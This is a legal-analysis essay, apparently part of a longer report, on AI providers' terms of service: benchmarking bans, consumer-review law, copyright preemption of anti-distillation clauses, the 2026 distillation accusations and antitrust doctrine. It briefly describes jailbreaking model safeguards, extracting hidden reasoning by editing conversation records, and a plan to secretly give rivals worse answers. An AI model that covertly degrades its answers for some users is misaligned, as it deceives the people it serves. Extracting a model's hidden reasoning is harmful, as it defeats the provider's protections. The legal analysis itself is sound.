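The company argued that it wanted reviewers to test the latest version. In July 2001 it adopted a replacement notice that served this purpose, asking testers only to check with the company that they had the right version. But the state produced a licence printed that September that still restricted benchmark results. The company also told investigators that it had never withheld consent or enforced the notice, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to Network World Fusion.

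Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* expressed hope that the decision would free database researchers to test commercial products. It said several researchers had considered challenging DeWitt clauses, but none had done so. Strict clauses were still common on Cube's 2022 list.

No vendor seems to have won a reported judgment over a DeWitt clause either. Such a suit would be awkward to bring, because a vendor seeking damages for lost sales would have to prove that the publication caused them. If the test was accurate, the vendor would be arguing in public that customers would have kept buying if they had not learned that its database was slow. An injunction would usually come too late, because the figures would already have been published.

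The clause may still be valid. Henderson and Lemley quote another scholar's remark that when freedom of contract conflicts with freedom of speech, "contract almost always wins". Vendors may also have had little need to sue, since Object Design kept its figures out of the OO7 benchmark with a lawyer's letter.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress dealt with the question more directly in 2016, when it passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act. The Act voids any term in a form contract that prohibits or restricts a customer's reviews, or that penalises the customer for them. A form contract sets a seller's standard terms for selling or leasing goods or services, and gives the customer no meaningful chance to negotiate them. The Act's definition of a review includes a "performance assessment", which describes a benchmark well. Merely offering a form contract with a forbidden term breaks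 the law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce. The FTC's first cases, in 2019, concerned an air-conditioning firm, a flooring seller and a company that ran horseback rides.

The Act protects only an "individual" who is a party to the contract. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription and posts test scores is clearly covered. Start-ups and universities are not individuals. If a university opens an API account, the professor who uses it is not a party to the contract, so the text of the Act does not protect the professor. A court could read the Act more broadly because Congress wanted honest reviews to reach buyers, but the word "individual" makes that reading difficult to justify.

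| Tester | Contract | Would the Act void a DeWitt clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Paid subscription in the hobbyist's name | Yes |
| Professor | The university's API account | Doubtful, because the university is the customer |
| Start-up | Standard API terms | No |
| Student | Free evaluation licence | Uncertain, because the developer may say it sold nothing |
| METR | Negotiated access agreement | No |

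The Act also has exceptions, including ones that let a seller forbid customers to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and sue for defamation. NVIDIA's evaluation licence defines benchmark results as confidential, so NVIDIA might claim that the confidentiality exception applies. The claim should fail, because the exception covers information "obtained from a person", and testers produce their results themselves. If defining results as confidential were enough, any business could get around the Act by defining its customers' opinions the same way.

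The Act applies less clearly to a term like Fireworks AI's, which forbids running the test but not publishing the results. An individual could argue that banning the test also restricts the assessment. But the Act covers communications, and a company could answer that its term doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

Serious efforts to find out what a model can do require an API account, usually in an institution's name. The Act therefore protects a hobbyist who runs a few hundred prompts better than it protects the research groups whose results matter most.

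### The European right to test

Under the EU's directive on computer programs, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works during ordinary use to discover the ideas behind it. Contract terms that take this right away are void.

The right to study a program can protect even a direct competitor. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of data analysis software from the American firm SAS Institute, studied how the software behaved and wrote a rival program. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that a licence could not stop a lawful user from studying a program in this way, and the English courts then decided for World Programming. American courts applied the licence terms to similar conduct. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld findings of breach of contract and fraud, which cost World Programming about $79 million after the trial court tripled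 the damages.

A hosted AI model probably falls outside the European right, because an API customer neither has a copy of the model nor runs it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does have a copy, but it is unsettled whether the weights count as a computer program. The right also covers only finding out how a program works and does not mention publishing the findings. It is therefore a better argument against a ban on testing than against Oracle's clause, which lets customers test as much as they like in private.

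### Who owns the answers

Competitive-use bans raise different problems. Suppose a start-up buys a million answers from a provider, trains a rival chatbot on them and posts the answers online. A second company then downloads them and trains another rival chatbot.

The provider would prefer to sue for copyright infringement, because copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw a contract. Henderson and Lemley argue that the provider has no copyright in the model's answers to rely on. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and in 2023 it compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author. If anyone can claim copyright in an answer, it is a user who contributed creative writing, not the provider.

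There are few objections to this premise. A provider might own a passage that its staff wrote and the model repeated, but a million ordinary answers would contain very few such passages.

The argument is less certain for weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and that these numbers work like a procedure, which copyright does not protect. A developer could reply that courts protect the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, which hardly anyone can read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the source code for such a program, while nobody wrote the weights. But developers make many more choices in training a model than a user makes in typing a prompt, so a court might find enough human authorship. Meta at first sent copyright takedown notices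 to websites that hosted leaked copies of Llama's weights, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

The software that runs a model is probably protected, but that does little for the developer because other software can run the same weights. The start-up in the example copied neither the software nor the weights.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Without a copyright, the provider has to sue for breach of contract, which is a state-law claim. Federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because if Congress left facts free for everyone to copy, a state should not be able to restrict that copying.

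Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an ordinary contract can create such an equivalent right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory sold on disc, against a buyer who had put the listings online. The court reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who agree to it. On this view, preemption almost never defeats a contract.

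The Second Circuit, which includes New York, has been more sceptical. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching Genius's terms by displaying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics. In 2022 the court held that copyright law displaced the claim because it was really an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, since a provider also tries to control the copying of text it doesn't own.

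The comparison is good but not perfect. The start-up opened an account, paid, and expressly promised not to train a rival, while Google was reading pages anyone could see. The promise also limits how the start-up uses the answers more than it limits copying, because the start-up may copy them into its own products or publish them. The Genius decision was also a summary order, which later courts need not follow.

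California matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based there, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is the hardest to classify. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey that grouped it with the circuits that follow *ProCD*, but they think it may since have joined those that reject it.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge, William Alsup, applied a broader form of preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it obstructs the aims of federal copyright law. The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. X did not own the posts, and Alsup concluded that X's terms would create a private copyright system, override fair use and take information out of the public domain. Henderson and Lemley think competitive-use bans would fail for the same reasons. But other judges may not adopt Alsup's approach, and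 he excluded from his ruling contracts that two sophisticated parties had negotiated.

Preemption covers only the kinds of work that copyright deals with, such as writing and pictures. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that no case had directly decided whether machine-written text counts when they wrote. They expect that it does, because preemption applies to facts in a book even though facts have no human author either. If a court disagreed, the provider's contract claim would not be preempted.

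A broader ban may survive copyright preemption more easily than a narrower one. OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models is close to a rule about copying, which exposes it to preemption. Anthropic's ban on building any competing product looks less like copyright, because a start-up can build a coding tool on Claude without keeping any of its answers. A judge could still refuse to enforce Anthropic's ban on public policy grounds as a restraint on competition.

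AI companies also argue against enforcing terms of use when they are the ones being sued. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, claiming that Anthropic had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. If Anthropic had won on that point, any customer accused of distilling Claude could have made the same argument. Henderson and Lemley had predicted in 2024 that this kind of conflict between a provider's legal positions would make providers reluctant to sue.

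A 2025 decision gives providers some encouragement. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a federal judge held that Ross, a start-up, had not made fair use of a legal database's summaries when it trained a competing search tool on them. Courts evidently dislike copying that produces a direct substitute. But Thomson Reuters could sue for copyright infringement because human editors had written the summaries, whereas a provider could not do so if a customer copied machine-written answers.

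### People who never agreed

The second company, which found the answers online, has a much simpler defence because it never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a particular object or piece of software against whoever later acquires it, but a chatbot's answer comes with no terms attached, and the provider has disclaimed ownership of it.

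The provider's best reply is to show that the two companies worked together. If the second company paid the start-up to collect the answers, the provider could sue it for inducing a breach of contract. The provider would need evidence of what the second company knew, and a court might hold that copyright law displaces this claim too. The claim would fail against someone who only downloaded a public file.

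The provider can still sue the start-up, but the start-up may have little money, and it would be hard to calculate how much a million answers contributed to somebody else's model. This weakness matters in practice because buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct collection, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

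### Hacking laws and digital locks

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Companies used to invoke it against users who broke their terms of service. The Supreme Court largely ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he misused it. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on the answers has breached the contract but has not violated the Act.

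Using fake accounts or stolen passwords raises separate legal issues. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud and produce harmful images. That complaint was not about competition.

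Another federal law forbids getting around digital locks on copyrighted works. It fits AI badly because a model's outputs have no copyright and a refusal to answer is not a digital lock. Researchers worried that testing a model's safeguards might break this law, so they asked the Copyright Office for an exemption. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office decided in 2024 that they didn't need one, because getting past such safeguards is not circumvention. An evaluator who jailbreaks a model may still lose their account, but has good grounds to think this law does not apply.

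### Copyright misuse

Courts may refuse to enforce a copyright if its owner uses it to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a company sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes. Its standard licence forbade customers to write any competing software for 99 years. A rival copied the program, but the appeals court threw out the infringement claim because of that ban, even though the rival had not agreed to it.

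Henderson and Lemley cite Lasercomb as a strong precedent against competitive-use bans, but there are two good objections. First, misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, and a provider with no copyright in its outputs would sue for breach of contract instead. Second, the term in Lasercomb stopped customers from competing at all, while an AI customer may build a rival product as long as it doesn't use the provider's service or outputs to do so.

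The copyright misuse doctrine threatens open-weight licences more, because they rely on copyright to bind people who got the weights from someone else. If Meta had sued over its old rule against using Llama 2 to improve other language models, the defendant could have argued that the weights were not protected by copyright and that, even if they were, Meta had misused its copyright.

### Secrets and negotiated terms

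Trade secret law gives providers a better argument than Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. They point out that a company can't call something secret while selling it to the public, and that federal law treats reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) as legitimate. A single chatbot answer is certainly not a secret.

A large collection of a model's answers may be a trade secret. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a website that drew them from a private database and gave them to the public for free. An appeals court held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though every quote was public, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. A model provider could make the same argument about distillation. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes reproduced part of an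 existing database, while a model's answers are new text from which a rival learns an ability. Still, the federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a lab that used false names to extract a model's hidden reasoning would be in a weak position.

Courts have also enforced contractual bans on reverse engineering against competitors. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld damages against a company that had reverse-engineered a rival's program in breach of the program's licence. Henderson and Lemley side with the dissenting judge, but the majority's view is the law in that court. World Programming also lost in America on similar facts.

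Providers have the strongest case for enforcement when the contract was negotiated. If two companies bargain over what one may do with the other's model, neither has imposed its terms on the public, so even Alsup's reasoning would not block enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI make such agreements with outside evaluators. An evaluator that published a redacted secret could not count on any of the defences available to an ordinary customer.

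### The accusations of 2026

The Chinese labs accused of distilling Claude seem to be ideal defendants, because they allegedly opened accounts under false names, which supports a fraud claim as well as one for breach of contract. Copyright law is less likely to displace the fraud claim than the contract claim, since copyright infringement does not require lying.

After its February accusation against three labs, Anthropic made a larger one against Alibaba in June 2026. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) puts the alleged campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 27 a day, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach. A university that made 20,000 attempts at a benchmark from one legitimate account would stand out far more than the average account in that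 campaign.

The White House joined the accusations in July, when Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30.

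The accused side has answered mainly through the press. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is a common technique, but that doesn't address the fake accounts. In July, Beijing made a counter-accusation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

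Chen and Zhang write that Anthropic is "using litigation to build barriers", but the accusation they describe was made in a letter, not a lawsuit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have sued any of these labs, so the two-year-old finding that no developer had gone to court over such terms probably still holds, although a private arbitration could have gone unnoticed.

Providers have good reasons not to sue. A judgment against a Chinese company would be hard to collect in China. The defendants could demand to see how the provider detects distillation and how it gathered its own training data. If the provider lost, its other customers would also learn that the ban was unenforceable.

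### Bills and sanctions

American companies have turned to the government instead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection, according to a July report by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The bill would create a public list of companies found to have extracted the abilities of American models. According to the same report, the White House considered existing anti-hacking and trade secret laws inadequate against large-scale distillation in a memorandum. Henderson and Lemley had argued something similar, but they mostly welcomed this gap in the law, at least for terms against competition, while the White House wanted to fill it.

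Critics cited in the report object that the bill relies too heavily on breach of a company's terms of service to decide what counts as illicit extraction. Private terms differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protection for open-source work and safety research.

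The objection is serious. If breaching a provider's terms could trigger federal sanctions, a competitive-use ban that a New York judge might refuse to enforce would have the force of law, and the provider could broaden it by editing a web page. Henderson and Lemley wanted legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are harmful, but a bill based on terms of service leaves that decision to the companies. The critics' definition would cover the 25,000 fake accounts but not a professor who trains a small model under their own name.

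The bill does not seem to have become law. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage on November 15, and also urged the government to put the accused labs on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign organizations. No lab had been added over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A milder bipartisan bill followed a week later and would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

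### Enforcement without a court

Providers can suspend an account in minutes, which is faster than any of these methods. Anthropic, for example, cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. A suspended customer then has to decide whether regaining access is worth a legal dispute. Most of the objections to a competitive-use ban are defences against a claim for money and don't oblige a provider to keep selling to someone, so a customer could be right about preemption and still have no access to the model.

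Identity checks make suspension harder to evade. In 2025 OpenAI began to require a government-issued identity document before an organization could use some of its most advanced models through the API, and one document could verify only one organization every 90 days. An operation that needed thousands of accounts would have to find thousands of people willing to lend their documents. The checks don't stop an operation from buying conversations from genuine customers. They also exclude honest researchers who lack an accepted document or who want to test a model anonymously because a provider that recognises an evaluator could treat its traffic differently.

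Providers can also change the product. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. Such a measure works equally well against people who never agreed to the provider's terms, and it doesn't depend on how a court interprets "compete". It can also hinder evaluators, because some tests require inserting text earlier in the conversation.

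The terms have the most effect on people who intend to obey them. Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Machine learning researchers seem to feel the same way. Some describe training on another company's outputs as stealing, and one prominent researcher reportedly left Google over claims, which Google denied, that it had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers.

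Large companies may hold back as well. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. The report doesn't show that a contract was the reason. If its account is right, though, one of China's largest AI developers gave up a useful technique without being sued. Labs that allegedly ignored the same terms had been publicly accused by late 2026, but apparently not sued.

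## Whether the terms raise antitrust concerns

An AI provider that adopts one of these terms independently probably doesn't break American antitrust law, mainly because no provider clearly has enough market power. Providers that agreed to adopt or enforce the terms together would run a much greater risk. Many providers now have similar competitive-use bans, which is legal as long as each provider decided on its ban independently.

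### The rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal "per se", meaning the court doesn't ask what effect they had. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits.

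The Supreme Court set out the steps of the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). American Express charged shops higher fees than Visa or MasterCard, and its contracts forbade shops to steer customers toward another credit card at the till. The federal government and several states sued. The Court applied the rule of reason because the restraint was vertical, meaning that it came from a contract between companies at different stages of supply, here a card network and the shops that used it.

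The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in a defined market, and thereby harms consumers. It can do this directly, by showing higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by showing that the defendant has market power and offering some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The defendant must then give a reason why the restraint helps competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive term would achieve the same benefit.

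In Ohio v. American Express, the government lost by five votes to four. It proved that shops paid higher fees, but the Court held that the government also had to account for the effect on cardholders, because every card sale needs both a shop and a cardholder. Card transactions had also grown by 30 percent in five years, which made it harder to argue that the restraint had reduced output. Selling access to a model doesn't require two groups of customers, so a court could limit its analysis to what API customers pay and get.

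The law professor Michael Carrier surveyed American rule-of-reason decisions in 2009 and found that plaintiffs failed at the first step in about 97 percent of them.

### Anthropic's ban, step by step

Suppose a start-up that wants to train a model on Claude's answers challenges the clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbids building competing products.

The clause is vertical because Anthropic is the start-up's supplier. If OpenAI were the customer, it could argue that the contract is really an agreement between competitors. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because OpenAI would be agreeing only to not use Claude to compete and could still compete without it.

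The start-up then has to define the market. Economists usually ask whether a company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise the price by about 5 percent. Suppose one company controlled all the leading closed models and sold 1,000 batches of answers at $10 each. Each batch costs $6 to produce, so the company's profit is $4,000. At $10.50, it would earn $4.50 a batch and need to sell 889 to make the same profit. If it lost more than 111 sales to open-weight models, the increase would reduce its profit, and the market would have to include open-weight models.

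A bank that needs the best available programming model might pay the extra 50 cents. But the start-up wants training data, which it can get from DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 3.1, because their licences permit training on the models' answers. The market that matters to the start-up is therefore probably wide, which weakens its case.

The next question is market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output. American Express had 26.4 percent of card transactions and Visa had 45 percent, but the Court did not decide whether American Express's share amounted to market power, because the government had stopped relying on that argument. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. The start-up could point to Fable 5's large lead over OpenAI's best score on FrontierCode in June 2026. However, ARC Prize was already testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and a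 lead of a few months looks more like the result of a good product than a sign of lasting market power.

To show harm, the start-up would need evidence that the ban kept out companies that would have made models cheaper or better. Its own lost business is not enough. Anthropic could answer, as American Express did, that the market has grown quickly under the ban. That proves little, since the market might have grown faster without the ban, but the start-up has to prove that it would have.

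Anthropic's best justification is that copying discourages investment in new models. Its safety argument would count for less in court than in public debate. The Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competitors may restrain trade because free competition would lead buyers to dangerous choices. Anthropic would do better to argue that the ban protects its investment in safer products, because that is a claim about competition.

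If the case reached the final step, the start-up could point to OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers from building competing models but not other competing products. OpenAI evidently thinks it can protect itself from distillation without a wider ban. Anthropic could defend its rule on training fairly easily, but it would have trouble explaining why it also needs to forbid a coding assistant whose developer pays for every answer.

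### A single vendor's DeWitt clause

The leading AI labs have no DeWitt clause in their ordinary terms, so NVIDIA's evaluation licence, which has one, is a better example. NVIDIA dominates the market for AI chips, but the licence covers software and models, where the company has many more rivals. A plaintiff would have to prove that NVIDIA has market power over those products, or that it used its power over chips to protect them. The licence's condition that testers use only NVIDIA chips might support the second argument.

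A DeWitt clause could harm buyers by keeping test results secret. Suppose two services each charge $10 an hour, and a standard job takes 60 minutes on the first and 48 minutes on the second. The job costs $10 on the first and $8 on the second. If buyers can see the test results, the slower service has to cut its price to $8 an hour or lose the customers who care only about cost. If a clause keeps the results secret, the slower service may be able to keep charging $10.

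Proving that this happened is harder, because no study in the database literature has measured how much testing the clauses suppress. An economist could start with Databricks, which dropped its DeWitt clause in November 2021, and compare published tests of its product before and after that date with tests of products whose vendors kept the clause.

A vendor would reply that bad tests mislead buyers, which is a legitimate concern about competition. But Amazon and Snowflake address that concern by requiring testers to disclose how they ran the test. A DeWitt clause is therefore harder to defend at the last step than a ban on distillation, if a plaintiff's case reaches that step.

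Evaluators would rarely be the right plaintiffs in an antitrust case. A private claim requires an injury of the kind the law is meant to prevent, such as a buyer paying too much or a rival losing sales to an unlawful restraint. A university's inability to publish a paper probably doesn't qualify, so it would have to rely on a buyer, a competing vendor or the government to sue.

### Cutting off a rival

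Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to a company acting alone. It forbids monopolising a market, or attempting to, by excluding rivals instead of competing on merit. Having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. American courts seldom find monopoly power when a company has less than half the market, and often look for a share of about two thirds.

Even a monopolist can usually refuse to sell to a rival. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the joint ticket, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales, apparently to weaken its rival.

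In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of liability. It rejected a claim by a customer of a competing telephone company that Verizon gave rivals poor access to its network. Unlike the ski company in *Aspen*, Verizon had not previously chosen to offer such access. The Court also worried that forcing companies to share would discourage investment and leave judges setting prices.

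Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI in 2025 resembles *Aspen* in some ways. Anthropic had been selling OpenAI access voluntarily, and it kept selling Claude to the public. But Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms and said benchmarking could continue, while the ski company in *Aspen* had no convincing business reason for its refusal. OpenAI also had strong models of its own. Unless Anthropic had monopoly power, it could refuse to deal with OpenAI for almost any reason.

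Windsurf had a somewhat better complaint, because Anthropic was refusing to supply a customer that competed with it only in a related market. Henderson and Lemley cite a similar argument by Lemley and Matthew Wansley, who propose that courts should allow dominant technology companies to turn away direct competitors in their main market, but not companies that compete with them further down the supply chain. The proposal applies to monopolists, so Windsurf would still have needed to show that Anthropic was one.

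Courts scrutinize a company more closely when it sells access only to customers who promise not to compete than when it simply refuses access. In *HiQ v. LinkedIn*, a trial court rejected the claim that LinkedIn had to give a data firm access to its site. But in *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court in the same district refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that signed non-compete agreements. That ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether LinkedIn had broken the law. Henderson and Lemley consider such non-compete conditions "significantly more problematic" than a plain refusal.

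The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged a similar condition. In December 2020 it accused Facebook of giving app developers access to important APIs only if they did not build competing features or promote rival networks. Federal judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in 2021. He held that Facebook could lawfully refuse competitors access as a general policy, and that the cutoffs the FTC described had happened too long ago to justify an injunction. The FTC later went to trial over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025, when Boasberg found that the company no longer had a monopoly. AI providers could cite both rulings, the second because their market changes even faster than Facebook's.

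Giving a rival worse answers is legally close to refusing to serve it, since the complaint in *Trinko* was also about poor service. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 would also have kept the worse answers secret, which could matter. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly, partly by misleading software developers. The developers thought programs made with its tools would run on any system, but the programs could depend on Windows. A dominant AI provider that secretly gave rival labs bad engineering advice might face a similar claim, and would be much safer refusing openly.

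### California's section 16600

California law may look like an easier way to challenge these terms. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), a case about an accountant's non-compete agreement, the California Supreme Court held that being reasonable was not enough to make such a restraint valid. As National Law Review (2020) notes, the decision seemed to void every restraint unless a statute allowed it.

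The court limited that rule in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020). Biogen had settled a dispute with another drug company, Forward, on the condition that Forward end its contract with a third company, Ixchel. Ixchel argued that section 16600 made the condition void. The court held that the section covers business deals as well as employment. However, it applied a rule of reason to business deals, and National Law Review quotes the test as whether the conduct "promotes or suppresses competition".

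A start-up that signed Anthropic's commercial terms would therefore face much the same questions under California law as under the Sherman Act. An individual user probably would too, since paying for a chatbot is not employment. The ban also restrains less than the accountant's agreement, which ruled out work for former clients altogether. A programmer who may not use Claude to build a rival can still build one with other tools.

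Section 16600 may still be useful as a defence. If Anthropic sued a customer for breach, the customer could ask the court not to enforce the clause, and would not have to prove any losses of its own.

### When many providers have similar terms

A customer who dislikes one provider's ban on competitive use may find nearly the same ban at another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have one, and ConductAtlas lists one at xAI too.

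Similar terms do not prove that companies agreed to adopt them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding into the others' territories. A complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible, such as messages between the companies or conduct that would have made no sense for a company acting alone.

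A competitive-use ban makes sense for a company acting alone. OpenAI is better off if rivals can't train on its outputs, whether or not Anthropic also has a ban. A vendor with a slow product likewise benefits from a DeWitt clause whether or not its rivals have one. But the vendor with the fastest product might prefer open testing, so every vendor adopting the clause in the same month would more strongly suggest an agreement.

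The terms differ in ways that colluding developers would probably have avoided. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found substantial variation. Meta dropped its ban on training in 2024, and DeepSeek permits distillation. An agreement to keep out new competitors would not work well if two large developers gave those competitors what they needed.

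Separate terms can still do more harm together than any one of them does alone. A start-up shut out by one provider can go to another, unless they all have the same ban. American courts sometimes take this into account. In *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), a case on minimum retail prices, the Supreme Court said a vertical restraint deserves more attention when many competing manufacturers use it. But a plaintiff would have to prove the harm that each defendant's own contracts caused.

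### An agreement to withhold information

The legal position changes if competitors decide together what buyers may know. In the 1970s, dental insurers in Indiana asked dentists for patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send the X-rays. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers in those areas had to check treatments in more expensive ways or not check them at all.

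The FTC ordered the group to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The Court applied the rule of reason but thought the answer was easy. The FTC did not need a detailed study of the market, because it had shown that insurers could not get the X-rays they wanted. It also did not have to prove that patients paid more. The Court said the dentists would have been wrong even if the X-rays were useless, because customers were entitled to decide that for themselves.

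If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that each would add a DeWitt clause to its terms, a court could condemn the agreement without the long market analysis that a single provider's clause would require. Buyers want benchmark results for the same reason that insurers wanted X-rays in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, to judge whether something is worth its price. The Supreme Court explained in *American Express* that an agreement between competitors not to compete is suspect in itself, while a vertical restraint often poses no risk to competition unless the company imposing it has market power.

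The labs might argue that publishing test results is dangerous. The dentists similarly argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court called this reasoning a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" because it assumed that informed customers would choose badly. The Court's objection is less convincing for a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, because publishing it could hurt people who never bought the model. Labs could probably defend an agreement to delay publishing such methods briefly while they fixed the fault, but they would have difficulty defending one that covered coding scores.

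Competitors may also agree on rules that make published information more reliable. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), another dentists' group restricted advertising about discounts and quality. The Supreme Court held that the lower court had condemned the rules too quickly, because limits on claims that patients could not check might prevent misleading advertising. By the same reasoning, labs could probably agree to disclose the number of attempts and the tools used for every score they publish. Such an agreement would be more like the database industry's audited tests than a DeWitt clause.

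METR's pilot with four labs came fairly close to raising an antitrust concern, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR says this was its own choice, and an evaluator may write its report as it likes. If the four companies had jointly required this as a condition of access, they would have been withholding a comparison that buyers might want, much as the dentists did.

### Sharing information about distillation

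Labs have a good reason to warn one another about distillation, because an operation that loses its accounts at one provider can open new ones at another. Whether these warnings raise antitrust concerns depends largely on what the labs share and whether each still makes its own decisions.

| What the labs do | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warning signs | Network addresses and traffic patterns of fake accounts | Low |
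| Share details of real customers | A named start-up's monthly volume and spending | Higher, because rivals learn whom to court and what they pay |
| Share a list of suspects | Each lab investigates and decides for itself | Moderate |
| Agree to ban the same customers | One lab's suspension applies at all of them | High |
| Agree on the wording of their bans | All forbid any competing product | High |

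American agencies have long accepted the sharing of technical information about attacks. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical data about attacks is very different from prices or business plans. A 2015 federal law also exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust claims. That law has an expiry date, which Congress has had to extend, so labs would need to check that it is still in force. They would also need to show that distillation through a paid account counts as a cyber threat, which is not obvious.

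A ban that competitors adopt together is much riskier, even if the people it targets are breaking the law. The dentists argued that Indiana law forbade insurers' staff to assess X-rays. The Supreme Court replied that the illegality of a practice does not by itself justify collusion among competitors to stop it. Courts are most likely to condemn a joint refusal to deal without further inquiry when companies with market power use it to discourage suppliers or customers from doing business with a competitor.

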